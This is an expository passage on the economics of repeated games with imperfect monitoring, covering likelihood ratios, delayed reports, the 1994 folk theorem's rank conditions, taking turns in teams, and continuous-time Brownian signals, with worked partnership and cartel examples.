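Players who work as agreed run a risk f of being punished, and shirking raises that risk by (ℓ − 1)f, where ℓ is the likelihood ratio. If ℓ is 3, for example, shirking adds twice the risk that honest players already run. A punishment that makes a potential shirker expect to lose an extra 1 therefore makes the group lose ½ in expectation when nobody shirks. In the partnership, π is 2 and g is 1, so the best payoff is 2 − ½ = 1.5. With the less noisy accounts of the earlier example, the ratio was 4 and the best payoff would be 1.67. A ratio of 101 would raise it to 1.99, while a ratio of 1.5 or less would leave the partners nothing to gain from cooperating.

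The discount factor has dropped out, as it did in the 1986 example. It only determines whether the players have enough to lose, since L cannot be larger than v. In the partnership this requires a δ of at least 0.77. At δ = 0.9 the partners stop working after 37 per cent of bad years, and the partnership lasts 27 years on average. At δ = 0.99 they stop after only 3.4 per cent of bad years, and it lasts 297 years on average. They value both arrangements at 1.5 because, although the second lasts eleven times as long, more patient partners give more weight to its end.

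More patient players have more to lose, so they can threaten heavier punishments. This lets them rely on rarer but stronger evidence of shirking, although it doesn't make a bad year any better as evidence. Suppose the partners also face a small risk of a lawsuit, with a yearly chance of 0.001 if both work and 0.02 if one shirks. The likelihood ratio is 20, so if they punish lawsuits but not bad years, they can each get 1.95. But a lawsuit is so unlikely even when one of them shirks that the threatened punishment has to be very large, and only partners with a δ of about 0.965 or more have that much to lose. Above that level, more patience again brings no gain.

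By the same reasoning, the best price wars are as harsh as possible and are triggered only by the prices that most strongly suggest overproduction. A milder punishment would need more triggers, including prices that are weak evidence of overproduction. In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) showed that a best symmetric equilibrium of Green and Porter's model needs only two levels of output. The firms begin with the low output of the best equilibrium. If the price lands in one range, they switch to the output of the worst equilibrium. A second range of prices then determines whether they stay there or return, so the war has no fixed length. The 1990 article extended this "bang-bang" property to a much wider class of games, in which continuation values between the best and worst extremes are unnecessary.

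### Accidents and discoveries

Partners can be patient because they discount the future at a low rate or because little time passes between their decisions. If t is the length of a period in years and r is the yearly discount rate, the discount factor is e^(−rt), which goes to 1 as either r or t goes to zero. When players see each other's actions, only the discount factor matters, and economists had come to treat the two kinds of patience as the same. Pearce and colleagues showed that with noisy signals, lowering the discount rate and shortening the period can have opposite effects, because a shorter period also contains less information.

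Signals that arrive at random moments but at a steady average rate follow a Poisson process. In this example, the signals are accidents in a factory, which happen once a year on average if both partners take care and three times a year if one of them shirks. Payoffs are as before, and each partner chooses once a year whether to work.

A single accident in a year is weak evidence of shirking, since careful partners have at least one in 63 per cent of years. Several accidents are much stronger evidence, because each additional one triples the likelihood ratio. The partners can therefore choose how many accidents in a year will trigger punishment. The last column of the table gives the highest discount rate at which they have enough to lose for the threat to deter shirking.

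| Accidents that trigger punishment | Chance if both work | Chance if one shirks | Likelihood ratio | Best payoff | Highest discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 8.0% | 58% | 7.2 | 1.84 | 64% |
| 5 or more | 0.37% | 18% | 50 | 1.98 | 30% |
| 8 or more | 0.001% | 1.2% | 1,160 | 1.999 | 2.3% |

The likelihood ratio has no upper limit, so as the discount rate goes to zero, the partners can require ever stronger evidence of shirking before they punish. Their payoff therefore approaches the efficient level of 2, even though the punishments are symmetric.

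Suppose the same partners, with a discount rate of 2 per cent, reconsider their efforts every hour. Careful partners will have two accidents in the same hour about once in 17,500 years. An hour's shirking raises that chance so little that even the threat of losing everything they have would provide less than a twentieth of the deterrence needed. They therefore have to rely almost entirely on single accidents, whose likelihood ratio is 3, and their best payoff falls from 1.999 to about 1.5. Counting accidents over the whole year would not solve this, because a partner who reached December without one would know they were safe from punishment that year and could stop taking care.

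Short periods do even more harm if the signals are good news. Suppose that the partners run a laboratory, which makes three discoveries a year on average if both work and one a year if either shirks. In the best equilibrium they cannot reward a discovery, because they have nothing better to offer than what they already get, so they can only punish the absence of discoveries. If they choose their efforts once a year, the probability of a year without discoveries is 5 per cent if both work and 37 per cent if one shirks. The likelihood ratio is 7.4, and the best payoff is 1.84. Unlike the factory owners, they cannot raise this payoff by being more patient, because a year without discoveries is already the strongest evidence of shirking that a year can provide.

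When the partners choose their efforts every six months, the likelihood ratio drops to 2.7 and the payoff to 1.42. With quarterly choices, the ratio is 1.65 and the payoff 0.46. If they can change their efforts more often than about every 74 days, the ratio is below 1.5 and they cannot cooperate at all. Almost every hour passes without a discovery whether or not anyone is working, so an hour without one is almost no evidence of shirking, and partners who punished it would be punishing each other nearly all the time.

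At low discount rates, being able to respond quickly hurts both pairs. The factory owners lose about half a unit each, and the researchers lose everything. Since 2007 economists have extended the comparison to signals that fluctuate continuously, such as Brownian motion.

### The advantage of late reports

The researchers' trouble comes partly from seeing each discovery as soon as it happens. Pearce and colleagues therefore varied the length of a period separately from the delay before the players learn the results. They found that a longer delay helps when the discount rate is low.

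In the partnership with good and bad years, where the best payoff was 1.5, an outside bookkeeper could instead show the partners the accounts only once every four years. The partners then agree to punish only if all four years were bad. If both always work, this has a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If one partner shirks in one of the four years, the probability triples to three in 10,000. The likelihood ratio for a single year's shirking is still 3, so the partners must still give up an expected value of half the gain from shirking to deter it. But they now give this up once every four years instead of once a year, because the same threat deters shirking in all four years.

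For patient partners the cost per year is therefore a quarter of what it was. With reports every t periods, the formula becomes

v = π − g/(t(ℓ − 1)),

which for t = 4 is 2 − 0.125 = 1.875. Shirking more than once does not pay either. Each further year of shirking triples the chance of four bad years again, so that someone who shirked in all four would gain four times as much as by shirking once but add 40 times as much risk.

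The delay is essential because if the partners saw the accounts every year, then nine times out of ten the first year would be good, both would know that four bad years in a row could no longer happen, and they would have no reason to work for the other three. A partner who has not seen the accounts must consider that every year so far may have been bad, in which case this year's result could decide whether all four are. Even the researchers who can change their efforts from hour to hour could cooperate if they were told only at the end of each year whether they had discovered anything. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, they would get about 1.5 each instead of nothing.

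Partners must be very patient for late reports to work, though, because the event that triggers the punishment is so rare. With yearly accounts they needed a δ of 0.77, and with reports every four years they need 0.9996. Reports every ten years would raise the payoff to 1.95, but only for partners whose discount factor is within four parts in ten billion of 1. Patient players can come as close to efficiency as they like, provided that the delay grows with their patience and that nobody can see the results early. The second condition is hard to meet in many businesses, since partners who draw an income from the firm can usually tell how it is doing.

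### When everyone pays

The formula π − g/(ℓ − 1) holds for groups that punish all their members together. Green and Porter had reason to assume joint punishment, because their firms sell the same product in one market and choose only their output. Even if the firms suspected one of them of overproducing, they could not lower the price for that firm alone. The partners also would not gain by punishing only one of themselves after a bad year, because a bad year is equally strong evidence against both.

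Other groups have better information about who shirked, and they can let one player gain what another loses. For them, the formula gives only the best that symmetric punishments can achieve, which may be far below what is possible. Levin attributes the inefficiency of the Green–Porter cartel to the restriction to symmetric strategies. This restriction matters even more in large groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky found in *Repeated Games with Many Players* (2026) that, in such groups, equilibria that generalise the strongly symmetric ones need far stricter conditions to support cooperation than other equilibria do.

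## Signals that tell players apart: the 1994 folk theorem and its conditions

Punishing all members of a group together wastes value. Nothing would be lost if the shirker compensated the others instead, but the group would need to know who shirked. The folk theorem that Levine and colleagues published in 1994 therefore requires that, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by the other. If the signals meet this condition, patient players can get as close to efficiency as they like, however noisy the signals are.

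### Evidence with and without a name on it

In the partnership example, the partners get 2 each if both work, and each can gain 1 by shirking. A bad year has probability 0.1 if both work and 0.4 if one shirks. Suppose an inspector also examines each partner's work separately once a year. The inspector finds a fault with probability 0.1 if that partner worked and 0.4 if they shirked, and the two findings are independent.

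| | Bad year | No fault | Fault by partner 1 only | Fault by partner 2 only | Fault by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both work** | 10% | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| **Partner 1 shirks** | 40% | 54% | 36% | 6% | 4% |
| **Partner 2 shirks** | 40% | 54% | 6% | 36% | 4% |

A fault and a bad year are equally strong evidence of shirking, since both have a likelihood ratio of 4. But only the inspector's findings help identify which partner shirked, because a bad year is equally likely whichever one does.

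If the partners see only the accounts, a bad year has to reduce each partner's future payoffs by 1/0.3 = 3.33, measured in today's payoffs. By the formula for joint punishment, each loses g/(ℓ − 1) a year on average, where g is the gain from shirking and ℓ the likelihood ratio, so together they lose 2g/(ℓ − 1), or 0.67. Kobayashi, Ohta and Sekiguchi (2008), in *Optimal Sharing Rules in Repeated Partnerships*, derived the loss for partners with different effort costs and skill. The total loss is then the sum of the partners' individual losses, each calculated with that partner's own g and ℓ. The highest total payoff they can reach when both work does not depend on how they divide the proceeds, because a larger share for one partner weakens that partner's temptation to shirk and strengthens the other's.

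If they see the inspector's findings, they can agree that a partner found at fault pays the other g/(μ − λ), where λ is the probability of a fault when that partner works and μ the probability when that partner shirks. Here the payment is again 3.33. Shirking raises a partner's probability of paying by 0.3, which costs 1 on average and cancels the gain from shirking. When both work, each pays 3.33 one year in ten and receives it equally often, so both keep their full 2 on average.

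Wolitzky works through this arrangement with money. A partner who refuses to pay loses the other's cooperation for good. At δ = 0.9, the payment lowers the partner's normalised payoff by 0.33 and the end of cooperation would lower it by 1.8, so the partner pays. Partners who can pay each other thus reach full efficiency at a discount factor well below 1.

### The conditions as matrices

With more than two actions, a shirker can imitate honest work in more complicated ways, so the theorem needs a general condition to rule this out. For each player i, the condition uses a matrix with one row for each of i's actions and one column for each signal, holding everyone else's actions fixed. Each row lists the probabilities of the signals when i takes that action. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted combination of the others.

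Individual full rank means that this matrix has rank |Aᵢ|, the number of actions player i has. No mixture of the player's other actions can then reproduce the signal distribution of a given action. The accounts satisfy this condition because the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) are not multiples of each other. Individual full rank is enough to deter any deviation if the players don't care how much value the punishments destroy.

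To deter deviations with transfers, the players must be able to tell one person's deviation from another's. The test for this stacks the matrices of players i and j. The row in which nobody deviates appears in both, so the rank of the combined matrix can be at most |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ| − 1. If it reaches this maximum, the actions have pairwise full rank. The inspector's findings meet this condition, but the accounts fail because their combined matrix has four rows with only two distinct ones, and the partners need a rank of 3.

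A matrix's rank cannot exceed its number of columns, so pairwise full rank requires at least |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ| − 1 signals. That means at least three signals for two partners with two actions each, and nineteen for two partners with ten levels of effort each. If there are enough signals, almost any assignment of probabilities to them satisfies the condition.

Pairwise identifiability is a weaker condition. It requires the rank of the combined matrix to equal the sum of the two separate ranks minus 1. Suppose a partner can shirk by sleeping or by reading the newspaper, with the same effect on the signals. Individual full rank then fails, because nobody can tell sleeping from reading. Pairwise identifiability can still hold, because it only requires that players can tell from the signals which partner shirked.

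### What the theorem promises

Levine and colleagues proved one version of the folk theorem for payoffs that improve on a one-shot equilibrium and another for every individually rational payoff. Both require the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players.

The more modest version uses a Nash equilibrium of the stage game as the worst punishment. Any payoffs in the interior of the feasible set that give everyone more than this equilibrium are PPE payoffs once δ is close enough to 1, provided that every combination of pure actions is pairwise identifiable or that at least one combination, possibly randomised, has pairwise full rank. One such combination is enough because adding a small chance of playing it to any other combination almost always produces a combination with pairwise full rank.

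The full version of the theorem covers payoffs down to the minmax level. To hold one player that low, the others may have to take actions that hurt themselves, and players must be able to tell from the signals whether they do. A sufficient additional condition is that every combination of pure actions has individual full rank. In the partnership, the two versions coincide because no punishment is harsher than mutual shirking.

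### Paying with future effort

Without money, a partner found at fault has to transfer continuation value to the other. Having the culprit work while the other shirks for a year would be wasteful, since it lowers the culprit's payoff by 3 and raises the other's by only 1. Patient partners can mostly avoid this by postponing the transfer. Both keep working, and their continuation values reflect how much one owes the other. A partner has to work alone only after building up a large debt, and the other's faults often cancel the debt before it gets that large.

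The proof makes this precise with the self-generating sets of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti. Suppose the partners want 1.95 each. We can draw a disc of radius 0.5 inside the set of feasible payoffs, with (1.95, 1.95) as its closest point to (2, 2). We then need to show that the disc is self-generating, so that the continuation values never have to leave it.

At (1.95, 1.95), on the edge of the disc, both partners should work. This gives each partner 2 today, slightly more than the overall target, so their continuation values can average slightly less than 1.95, just inside the disc. A fault then moves the continuation values parallel to the disc's tangent at (1.95, 1.95), so that one partner gains exactly what the other loses. Because the disc curves away from this tangent, the transfer must be small enough to keep the continuation values within the disc.

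At δ = 0.99, a fault by one partner moves the pair about 0.048 along the line. Over that distance the edge of the disc curves away by about 0.0023, but the partners have only 0.0007 of room, so the continuation values fall outside the disc. At δ = 0.999 the transfer is a tenth as long. The edge curves away by only 0.00002 and the room is 0.00007, so the continuation values stay inside. The transfers fit once δ is above about 0.997, because the distance the edge curves away shrinks with the square of 1 − δ, while the room shrinks only in proportion to 1 − δ.

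Elsewhere on the edge, the partners use other actions. For instance, partner 1 works alone if partner 2 is far ahead. Where one player's payoff is highest, transfers to that player are impossible, but they are also unnecessary because the player is already choosing their best action. With three or more players, transfers between pairs can be combined into any transfer the group needs, so the rank conditions compare only two players at a time.

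Songzi Du noticed an error in the published proof of a lemma used for the theorem. The lemma states that if an action combination can be enforced at all and is pairwise identifiable, then transfers alone can enforce it. The lemma is correct, and the three economists supplied a new proof in an *Erratum*. They treat the search for suitable transfers as a linear programme, which has a solution unless some mixture of the two players' deviations is profitable and leaves the signals unchanged. Pairwise identifiability means that any such mixture splits into one undetectable mixture for each player separately. Neither can be profitable, because then the actions could not be enforced at all.

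The theorem requires only that the signals distinguish the players, however faintly. An inspector who finds faults with probability 0.10 in honest work and 0.11 in a shirker's would also meet this requirement. The payment would then be 100 instead of 3.33, and on the disc above δ would have to be at least about 0.999996.

### Why the earlier examples were inefficient

In the 1986 partnership, a little less effort from either partner lowers the chance of success by the same amount. Each partner's matrix has a rank of 2, so pairwise identifiability requires a combined rank of 3. The combined matrix has only two columns, one for each outcome, so its rank cannot exceed 2. The condition would still fail if each partner had just two levels of effort, or if one were asked to work harder than the other.

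The Green–Porter cartel is different, because a price can take many values. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) point out in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* that its members cannot identify a cheat because they all produce the same amount, so extra output from any of them has the same effect on the price. According to a passage quoted in the memo *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005), letting the members behave even slightly differently from one another solves this problem.

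Surprisingly, slight differences are enough, and the partnership shows how they work. Suppose years can be good, middling or bad, with probabilities that depend only on how many partners work. If both are supposed to work every year, the signals have the same probabilities whichever partner deviates. Now suppose partner 2 deliberately shirks at random in one year out of twenty. If partner 1 shirks too, there will be some years when neither works, which never happens if partner 1 works as agreed.

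The partners can therefore charge partner 2 for evidence that exactly one of them worked and partner 1 for evidence that neither did. If the signals distinguish the three cases, the partners can set the payments so that partner 2 pays 1 on average when one works, and partner 1 pays 38 on average when neither does. Partner 2 gains 1 by shirking and pays 1 on average, so it is willing to randomise. If partner 1 shirks, it receives 1 with probability 0.95 and pays 38 with probability 0.05, an average loss of 0.95. If it works, it receives 0.05 on average. The difference of 1 exactly offsets what partner 1 gains by shirking. The pair lose only the output of partner 2's idle years, and their total is 3.9 out of a possible 4. They can come closer to 4 by making the idle years rarer, but this requires larger payments and more patience.

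This scheme depends on partner 2 being exactly indifferent. If its rewards and penalties take the form of continuation values, a slightly different discount factor breaks that indifference. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) requires strategies to remain an equilibrium for all sufficiently high discount factors, and finds that this requirement hurts players more as monitoring gets worse. Randomisation matters more when signals are poor, and it is the hardest part of a strategy to enforce without knowing the discount factor.

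### Measuring the loss when the theorem fails

Fudenberg and Levine developed a method for calculating what patient players can achieve, whether or not the rank conditions hold. The method replaces the repeated game with a collection of one-period problems. They first presented it in a working paper, *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information* (1989). *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (1994) is the published version and uses a partnership as an example.

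Choose a weight λᵢ for each player's payoff and an action combination a. Let xᵢ(y) be the change in player i's continuation value after signal y, measured in today's payoffs. Then find the payoffs vᵢ with the highest weighted sum that satisfy three constraints:

- vᵢ = uᵢ(a) + Σ p(y | a) xᵢ(y) for every player, so that payoffs add up;
- vᵢ is at least what player i would get, counting the xᵢ(y), from any other action;
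- Σ λᵢxᵢ(y) ≤ 0 after every signal.

The last constraint lets the players transfer or destroy weighted value but not create it, because players whose weighted sum is already at its highest cannot promise a higher one. The highest weighted sum that any actions allow is called the maximal score for those weights.

With equal weights and only the accounts as a signal, each partner's continuation value must be 3.33 lower after a bad year than after a good one. The two values cannot sum to more than zero after a good year, so they sum to at most −6.67 after a bad one. A bad year has probability 0.1, so the expected loss is 0.67 and the score is 4 − 0.67 = 3.33. With the inspector, the 3.33 that one partner loses goes to the other, so the total does not fall and the score is 4.

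Each set of weights rules out the payoffs whose weighted sum exceeds its score. The payoffs that no set of weights rules out form a set that contains every PPE payoff at every discount factor. Fudenberg and Levine showed that the PPE payoffs fill this set as δ goes to 1, if the set has as many dimensions as there are patient players. The discount factor does not appear in the problems to be solved, which explains why it canceled out of the formulas for partnerships and cartels.

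One of their applications concerns two competing capitalists who each know more about their own efforts than the other does. Both can end up worse off if they merge their firms and split the profits, because they then have one set of profits to judge each other by instead of two.

Good signals are not enough if some players play only once. A numerical example from the working paper can be read as a firm that meets a new customer every period. Customers choose the purchase the firm likes best only if they put the chance of high quality between ½ and 100/101. The firm must therefore randomise between high quality, which earns it 2 from that purchase, and low quality, which earns it 4. To keep the firm indifferent, low quality must lead to a punishment worth 2. If everyone can observe quality afterwards, the firm gets 2 on average. If the report on quality is wrong one time in ten, the firm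 is sometimes punished after delivering high quality, and the maximal score is 1.75. The signals have pairwise full rank, and two long-lived players with the same payoffs would lose nothing in the limit. But a customer who never returns has no continuation value, so value cannot be transferred between the customer and the firm.

The calculation originally gave no answer when the surviving payoffs had too few dimensions. Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi (2007), in *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient*, removed this limitation by repeating the calculation. They restrict all continuation values to the line or plane containing the surviving payoffs and solve the problems again, until the payoffs that survive have the same dimension as that line or plane, or none survive.

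This also makes it possible to study groups that restrict themselves. In a strongly symmetric equilibrium, all continuation values lie on the line where the partners' payoffs are equal. If partners with an inspector insist on such an equilibrium, the best they can do is punish only when the inspector faults both of them. This event is four times as likely if one shirks, so each loses 1/(4 − 1) and gets 1.67. They do no better than with the accounts alone, because they can't use the inspector's information about who was at fault without treating each other differently.

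Players can also use only continuation values on the efficient frontier. If the calculation leaves a range of payoffs there, they can reach payoffs within that range exactly, at some δ below 1. The players also never all want to abandon such an equilibrium, because when every continuation value is efficient, forgiving one player always hurts another. By contrast, partners who punish a bad year by ceasing to work would both prefer to forgive it and start again, and if they expect to do so, the threat no longer deters them.

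Fudenberg and colleagues also corrected the 1994 article's claim that a combination of actions can attain its full weighted payoff only if transfers alone can enforce it. The claim is true if every signal can occur under the agreed actions. Otherwise, the players can attach a wasteful punishment to a signal that occurs only if someone deviates, without lowering their payoffs when everyone complies. The partners in the 1986 model punished failure in this way when they worked so hard that failure was impossible unless someone deviated.

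### Taking turns

All these losses come from having to motivate two people with the same signal. A team can avoid that by letting someone shirk. Kobayashi, Ohta and Sekiguchi (2009), in *Optimal Shirking in Teams*, show that for some teams that see only success or failure, the best public equilibrium always excuses at least one member from work.

Suppose two partners share a venture that succeeds with probability 0.02 if neither works, 0.12 if one does and 0.22 if both do. Success is worth 9 to each, and effort costs 1. A partner's effort raises their own expected return by only 0.9, so each would rather shirk, although it raises the combined return by 1.8. After the cost of effort, the two together expect 0.36 if neither works, 1.16 if one does and 1.96 if both do.

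Failure is likely even when both players work, so it is only weak evidence of shirking. Its probability is 0.78 if both work and 0.88 if one shirks, a likelihood ratio of only 1.13. Punishing failure would destroy 1.56 in payoffs. If both players worked at the start of the best equilibrium, their total payoff could therefore be at most 0.40, hardly more than they get by doing nothing.

They can do much better if one works and the other rests until the venture succeeds, and then they swap. The worker's effort brings forward the day when it is the other's turn. Since success benefits the worker and costs the other partner the privilege of resting, it transfers continuation value and burns none. Write π₀ and π₁ for the probability of success with no worker and with one, X for the total value of success and c for the cost of effort. Sufficiently patient partners can take turns in this way if

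π₁(π₁ − π₀)X > (π₁ + π₀)c.

In the example, the left side is 0.216 and the right side is 0.14, and the partners are patient enough if δ is at least 0.57. They then get 1.16 in total. If the best public equilibrium started with everyone working, its total could be at most 0.40 in this example. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, when an equilibrium with one resting member has a total above that bound, no public equilibrium has a higher total. The result also holds for larger teams.

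The resting partner might be tempted to sabotage the venture to keep resting. Kobayashi and colleagues show that this temptation never changes the condition. In the example, keeping the privilege of resting is worth at most about 4.2 to the resting partner, while a success is worth 9.

Taking turns still falls short of the 1.96 that both could produce. But the condition does not involve the probability of success when both work, so it also applies to partnerships with decreasing returns, in which a second worker adds less than the first. If that probability is 0.16 instead of 0.22, the second partner's effort adds only 0.72 to the total before subtracting its cost of 1, so it is efficient for only one partner to work. Taking turns then gives the partners the full efficient total of 1.16 at any δ of at least 0.57, even though they have only one noisy signal of success or failure. The rank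 conditions are sufficient for efficiency, but they are not necessary here.

van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2013), in *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion about resources that only one person should use at a time, such as a radio channel on which transmissions interfere. A single alarm that becomes more likely when anyone intrudes is enough, because the others can all compensate the current user without knowing which of them intruded. Their result gives an explicit minimum for δ, which may be far below 1, and a procedure for computing whose turn it is. With two players, any efficient payoffs that can be sustained at some δ can be sustained at every δ above a common threshold, and further patience adds nothing.

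### Remembering one's own effort

Fudenberg and Levine's calculation applies only to PPE, in which players ignore their own past actions. The restriction matters when a signal is more informative to a player who remembers what they did. For example, suppose the partners' payoffs are still 2, 3, −1 and 0, but a bad year has probability 0.2 if both work, 0.3 if one shirks and 0.9 if both do. A bad year is then weak evidence of the other's shirking for a partner who worked, with a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, but stronger evidence for one who shirked, with a ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3.

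No PPE of this game gives the partners more than 1 each on average, which they can get by taking turns. Suppose instead that each partner usually works but occasionally shirks in secret. A partner stops working if a bad year follows their own secret shirking, and only then. A partner who has stopped starts again with some probability after each good year. At δ = 0.99, the probabilities of shirking in secret and of starting again are both about 1.3 per cent.

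Working and shirking are then equally good for each partner, whatever the other is doing, so neither has to guess whether the other has stopped. Each gets 1.46, rising towards 1.5 as δ goes to 1. The loss of ½ is again 1/(ℓ − 1), but here ℓ is 3, a ratio that only a partner who has just shirked can use. Kandori and Obara's equilibria for the repeated prisoner's dilemma have the same structure: each player has two states, and their best choice does not depend on the other's state.

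So even when every PPE is inefficient, patient players can sometimes lose less by using private strategies. In this example, private strategies close only half of the gap between 1 and the efficient payoff of 2. They can also be useless, as with the original accounts. There, a bad year has a likelihood ratio of 4 for a partner who worked and only 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for one who shirked, so a partner who shirked to test the other would learn less.

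### When each player sees something different

Many groups have no public signal. For example, each firm in an industry may see only its own sales. Under such private monitoring, players do not know what the others have seen, so they cannot simply agree that a bad signal starts a punishment.

A version of the 1994 theorem still holds when each player sees a slightly different copy of the public signal, as long as the copies almost always agree. *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2006) first shows that under full rank, players can use strategies that depend only on a limited stretch of past signals to reach the payoffs above a one-shot equilibrium if there are two players, and the payoffs above the minmax if there are more. Limited memory keeps a disagreement about one old signal from disrupting cooperation forever, so the result extends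 to players whose signals differ slightly.

When the signals differ more, communication can help. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2012) lets players exchange unverifiable messages that have no direct effect on payoffs. Individual full rank is then sufficient for the version of the folk theorem that covers payoffs better than those of a one-shot equilibrium. In 2022 Sugaya published a folk theorem that needs no communication and holds for almost all private signal structures, provided that each player can receive enough different signals.

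Players can therefore benefit from seeing less of what the others see, just as the partners with yearly accounts benefited from late reports. But the 2022 theorem does not cover two partners who share a single record of successes and failures, because they have too few signals and always see the same ones.

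## Short periods and large groups: noise against patience, since 2007

The 1994 theorem holds the signals and the number of players fixed while δ goes to 1. In many relationships these change together. Partners who reconsider their efforts every week instead of every year discount less between decisions, but a week's accounts also contain less information than a year's. A cartel that takes in new members has to judge more firms by the same market price. Since 2007 economists have worked out how much noise a given amount of patience can overcome.

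### A signal that never stops moving

The accidents and discoveries in the 1991 examples arrive in jumps. Other signals, such as market prices, fluctuate continuously, and the standard way to model them is Brownian motion, a random movement around a steady trend called the drift. Over a period of length Δ, the drift moves the signal by an amount proportional to Δ, while the standard deviation of the random movement is proportional to √Δ, so in a short period the random part is much larger.

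Suppose the partners, with the same yearly payoffs as before, watch an index of how the business is doing. If one of them shirks for a year, the index falls by one standard deviation of its random yearly movement. Shirking for a week lowers the index by 1/52 as much, but the index's random movement over a week is about a seventh of the yearly one. A week's shirking therefore lowers the index by only 0.14 of a weekly standard deviation.

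The gain from shirking for one period is of order Δ. The partners can lose only a limited amount, so shirking must raise the probability of punishment by order Δ too if it is to be deterred. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, explain that a test of a Brownian signal that does this also punishes honest players with a probability of order √Δ in each period. A year has 1/Δ periods, so the expected number of undeserved punishments per year is of order 1/√Δ, which grows without limit as periods get shorter. If the signal moves in jumps instead, the probability of a mistake is only of order Δ per period, so the yearly number stays bounded.

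The table shows the effect on partners who punish each other jointly and have a discount rate of 2 per cent a year.

| Partners choose effort | Effect of shirking for one period, in standard deviations | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| Every month | 0.29 | 1.37 |
| Every two weeks | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Every week | 0.14 | 0 |

More patience helps, but slowly. With weekly choices, partners whose discount rate was a hundred times lower, at 0.02 per cent, would get 0.86. As the discount rate went to zero with the period still at a week, their payoff would approach 2, because very large falls in the index are very strong evidence of shirking. But if the period shrinks while the discount rate stays fixed, they end up with nothing.

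### Why quick firms cannot collude

Sannikov and Skrzypacz showed in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007) that firms' ability to respond quickly can make any collusive scheme fail, even though it gives a cheat less time to profit. A 2004 version of the article lists three conditions under which two firms cannot collude: the price depends only on their total output, they can respond quickly to new information, and that information does not arrive in jumps.

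The result covers asymmetric equilibria, so it is stronger than the table above, and it holds even if the firms can pay each other. Payments don't help because the price does not show which firm overproduced, so both firms would have to lose money after a low price. They would have to destroy that money, and with a Brownian signal they would destroy it too often. The result also holds if prices tend to return to a normal level after a shock.

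### What Brownian signals can still do

The result changes if the signals distinguish the players. Suppose each partner has a separate index, and a year's shirking lowers the shirker's own index by one unit, which is also the standard deviation of its yearly random movement. Each partner agrees to pay the other 1 for every unit their own index falls below its expected level, and receives 1 for every unit it rises above that level. A partner who shirks for a week saves 1/52 and expects to pay 1/52 more. The same rate of payment works for a day or an hour, and because one partner receives whatever the other pays, payments caused by bad luck don't reduce the pair's combined payoff.

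Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010) generalised this contrast to two-player games with any finite number of actions. By a theorem of probability, any signal whose changes are independent and follow the same distribution over time splits into a Brownian part and Poisson jumps. For example, a team inside a firm may see its project advance gradually but also learn from sudden breakdowns. Colluding firms in a chemicals market can follow futures prices almost continuously and occasionally see a large customer place an order.

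When players can change their actions often enough, they can do almost as well as possible by using jumps to transfer or burn continuation value, and Brownian movements only to transfer it, in proportion to the movements, as in the partners' agreement. As with the factory accidents, waiting for two jumps in the same short period deters almost nothing. Combining jumps with Brownian movements adds little, because a single jump is so much more informative than the movement around it.

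The proportional rule follows from the shape of the set of payoffs the players can promise each other. Where the edge of this set is curved, the loss from a transfer grows with the square of its size, so many small transfers lose less in total than a few large ones. Sannikov and Skrzypacz used these restrictions to construct a set of payoffs that no pure-strategy equilibrium can exceed at a given discount rate once periods are short enough. In almost all games, players can reach any payoff inside that set if the discount rate and the period length are both close enough to zero.

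### The folk theorem in continuous time

One can also let players change their actions at any moment, instead of shortening the period step by step. Yuliy Sannikov analysed such games for two players in 2007, and Bernard and Frei (2016) extended the analysis to any number of players in *The folk theorem with imperfect public information in continuous time*. Bernard and Frei hold the noise fixed, lower the discount rate r, and prove a folk theorem even though the signal is purely Brownian.

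Their proof resembles that of 1994, and the earlier disc, with (1.95, 1.95) on its edge, illustrates it. With separate indices, the random transfers push the partners' continuation values back and forth along the tangent, which carries them out of the disc at an average rate of 4r² a year. Because the partners earn slightly more than their target by both working, the values can also drift inwards, at a rate of 0.07r a year. At (1.95, 1.95), the inward drift is stronger if r is below about 1.8 per cent. A low enough r always makes the inward drift stronger, because r² shrinks faster than r.

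In the same calculation, if the indices were twice as noisy, the discount rate r would have to be a quarter as high, at 0.44 per cent. Bernard and Frei prove that, in general, the set of equilibrium payoffs depends on the discount rate and the noise only through the signal-to-noise ratio divided by √r. Players who are four times as patient but have signals half as good can therefore get the same payoffs by using the same strategies at a quarter of the speed.

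This is consistent with the impossibility of collusion. Bernard and Frei require signals that distinguish the players, much as the 1994 theorem does, plus some technical conditions on best responses. A price that depends only on total output does not distinguish the firms, so those in the 2007 model have no useful transfers to make at any discount rate. The two results also concern different limits. At a fixed r, even players whose signals do distinguish them can remain short of efficiency in continuous time, because the loss from curvature disappears only as r goes to zero.

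In the equilibria that Bernard and Frei construct, players keep the same action for a while and change it only at random moments. No one yet knows whether more patience always enlarges the set of equilibrium payoffs in these games. Bernard and Frei show that it does if the players can also observe a public random device. The players use the device to add noise to the better information that patience gives them.

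### When shirking makes the signal more volatile

Brownian signals are such poor triggers for joint punishments because the models assume that shirking affects only the signals' drift. Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, also let shirking affect the variance. In their model, one long-lived player faces a new opponent in every period, like the earlier firm with one-time customers, so every punishment destroys value.

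| Signal as periods shrink | Best the long-lived player can do |
|---|---|
| Jumps that suggest cheating | More than the one-shot equilibrium, if they are informative enough |
| Jumps that suggest good conduct | The one-shot equilibrium |
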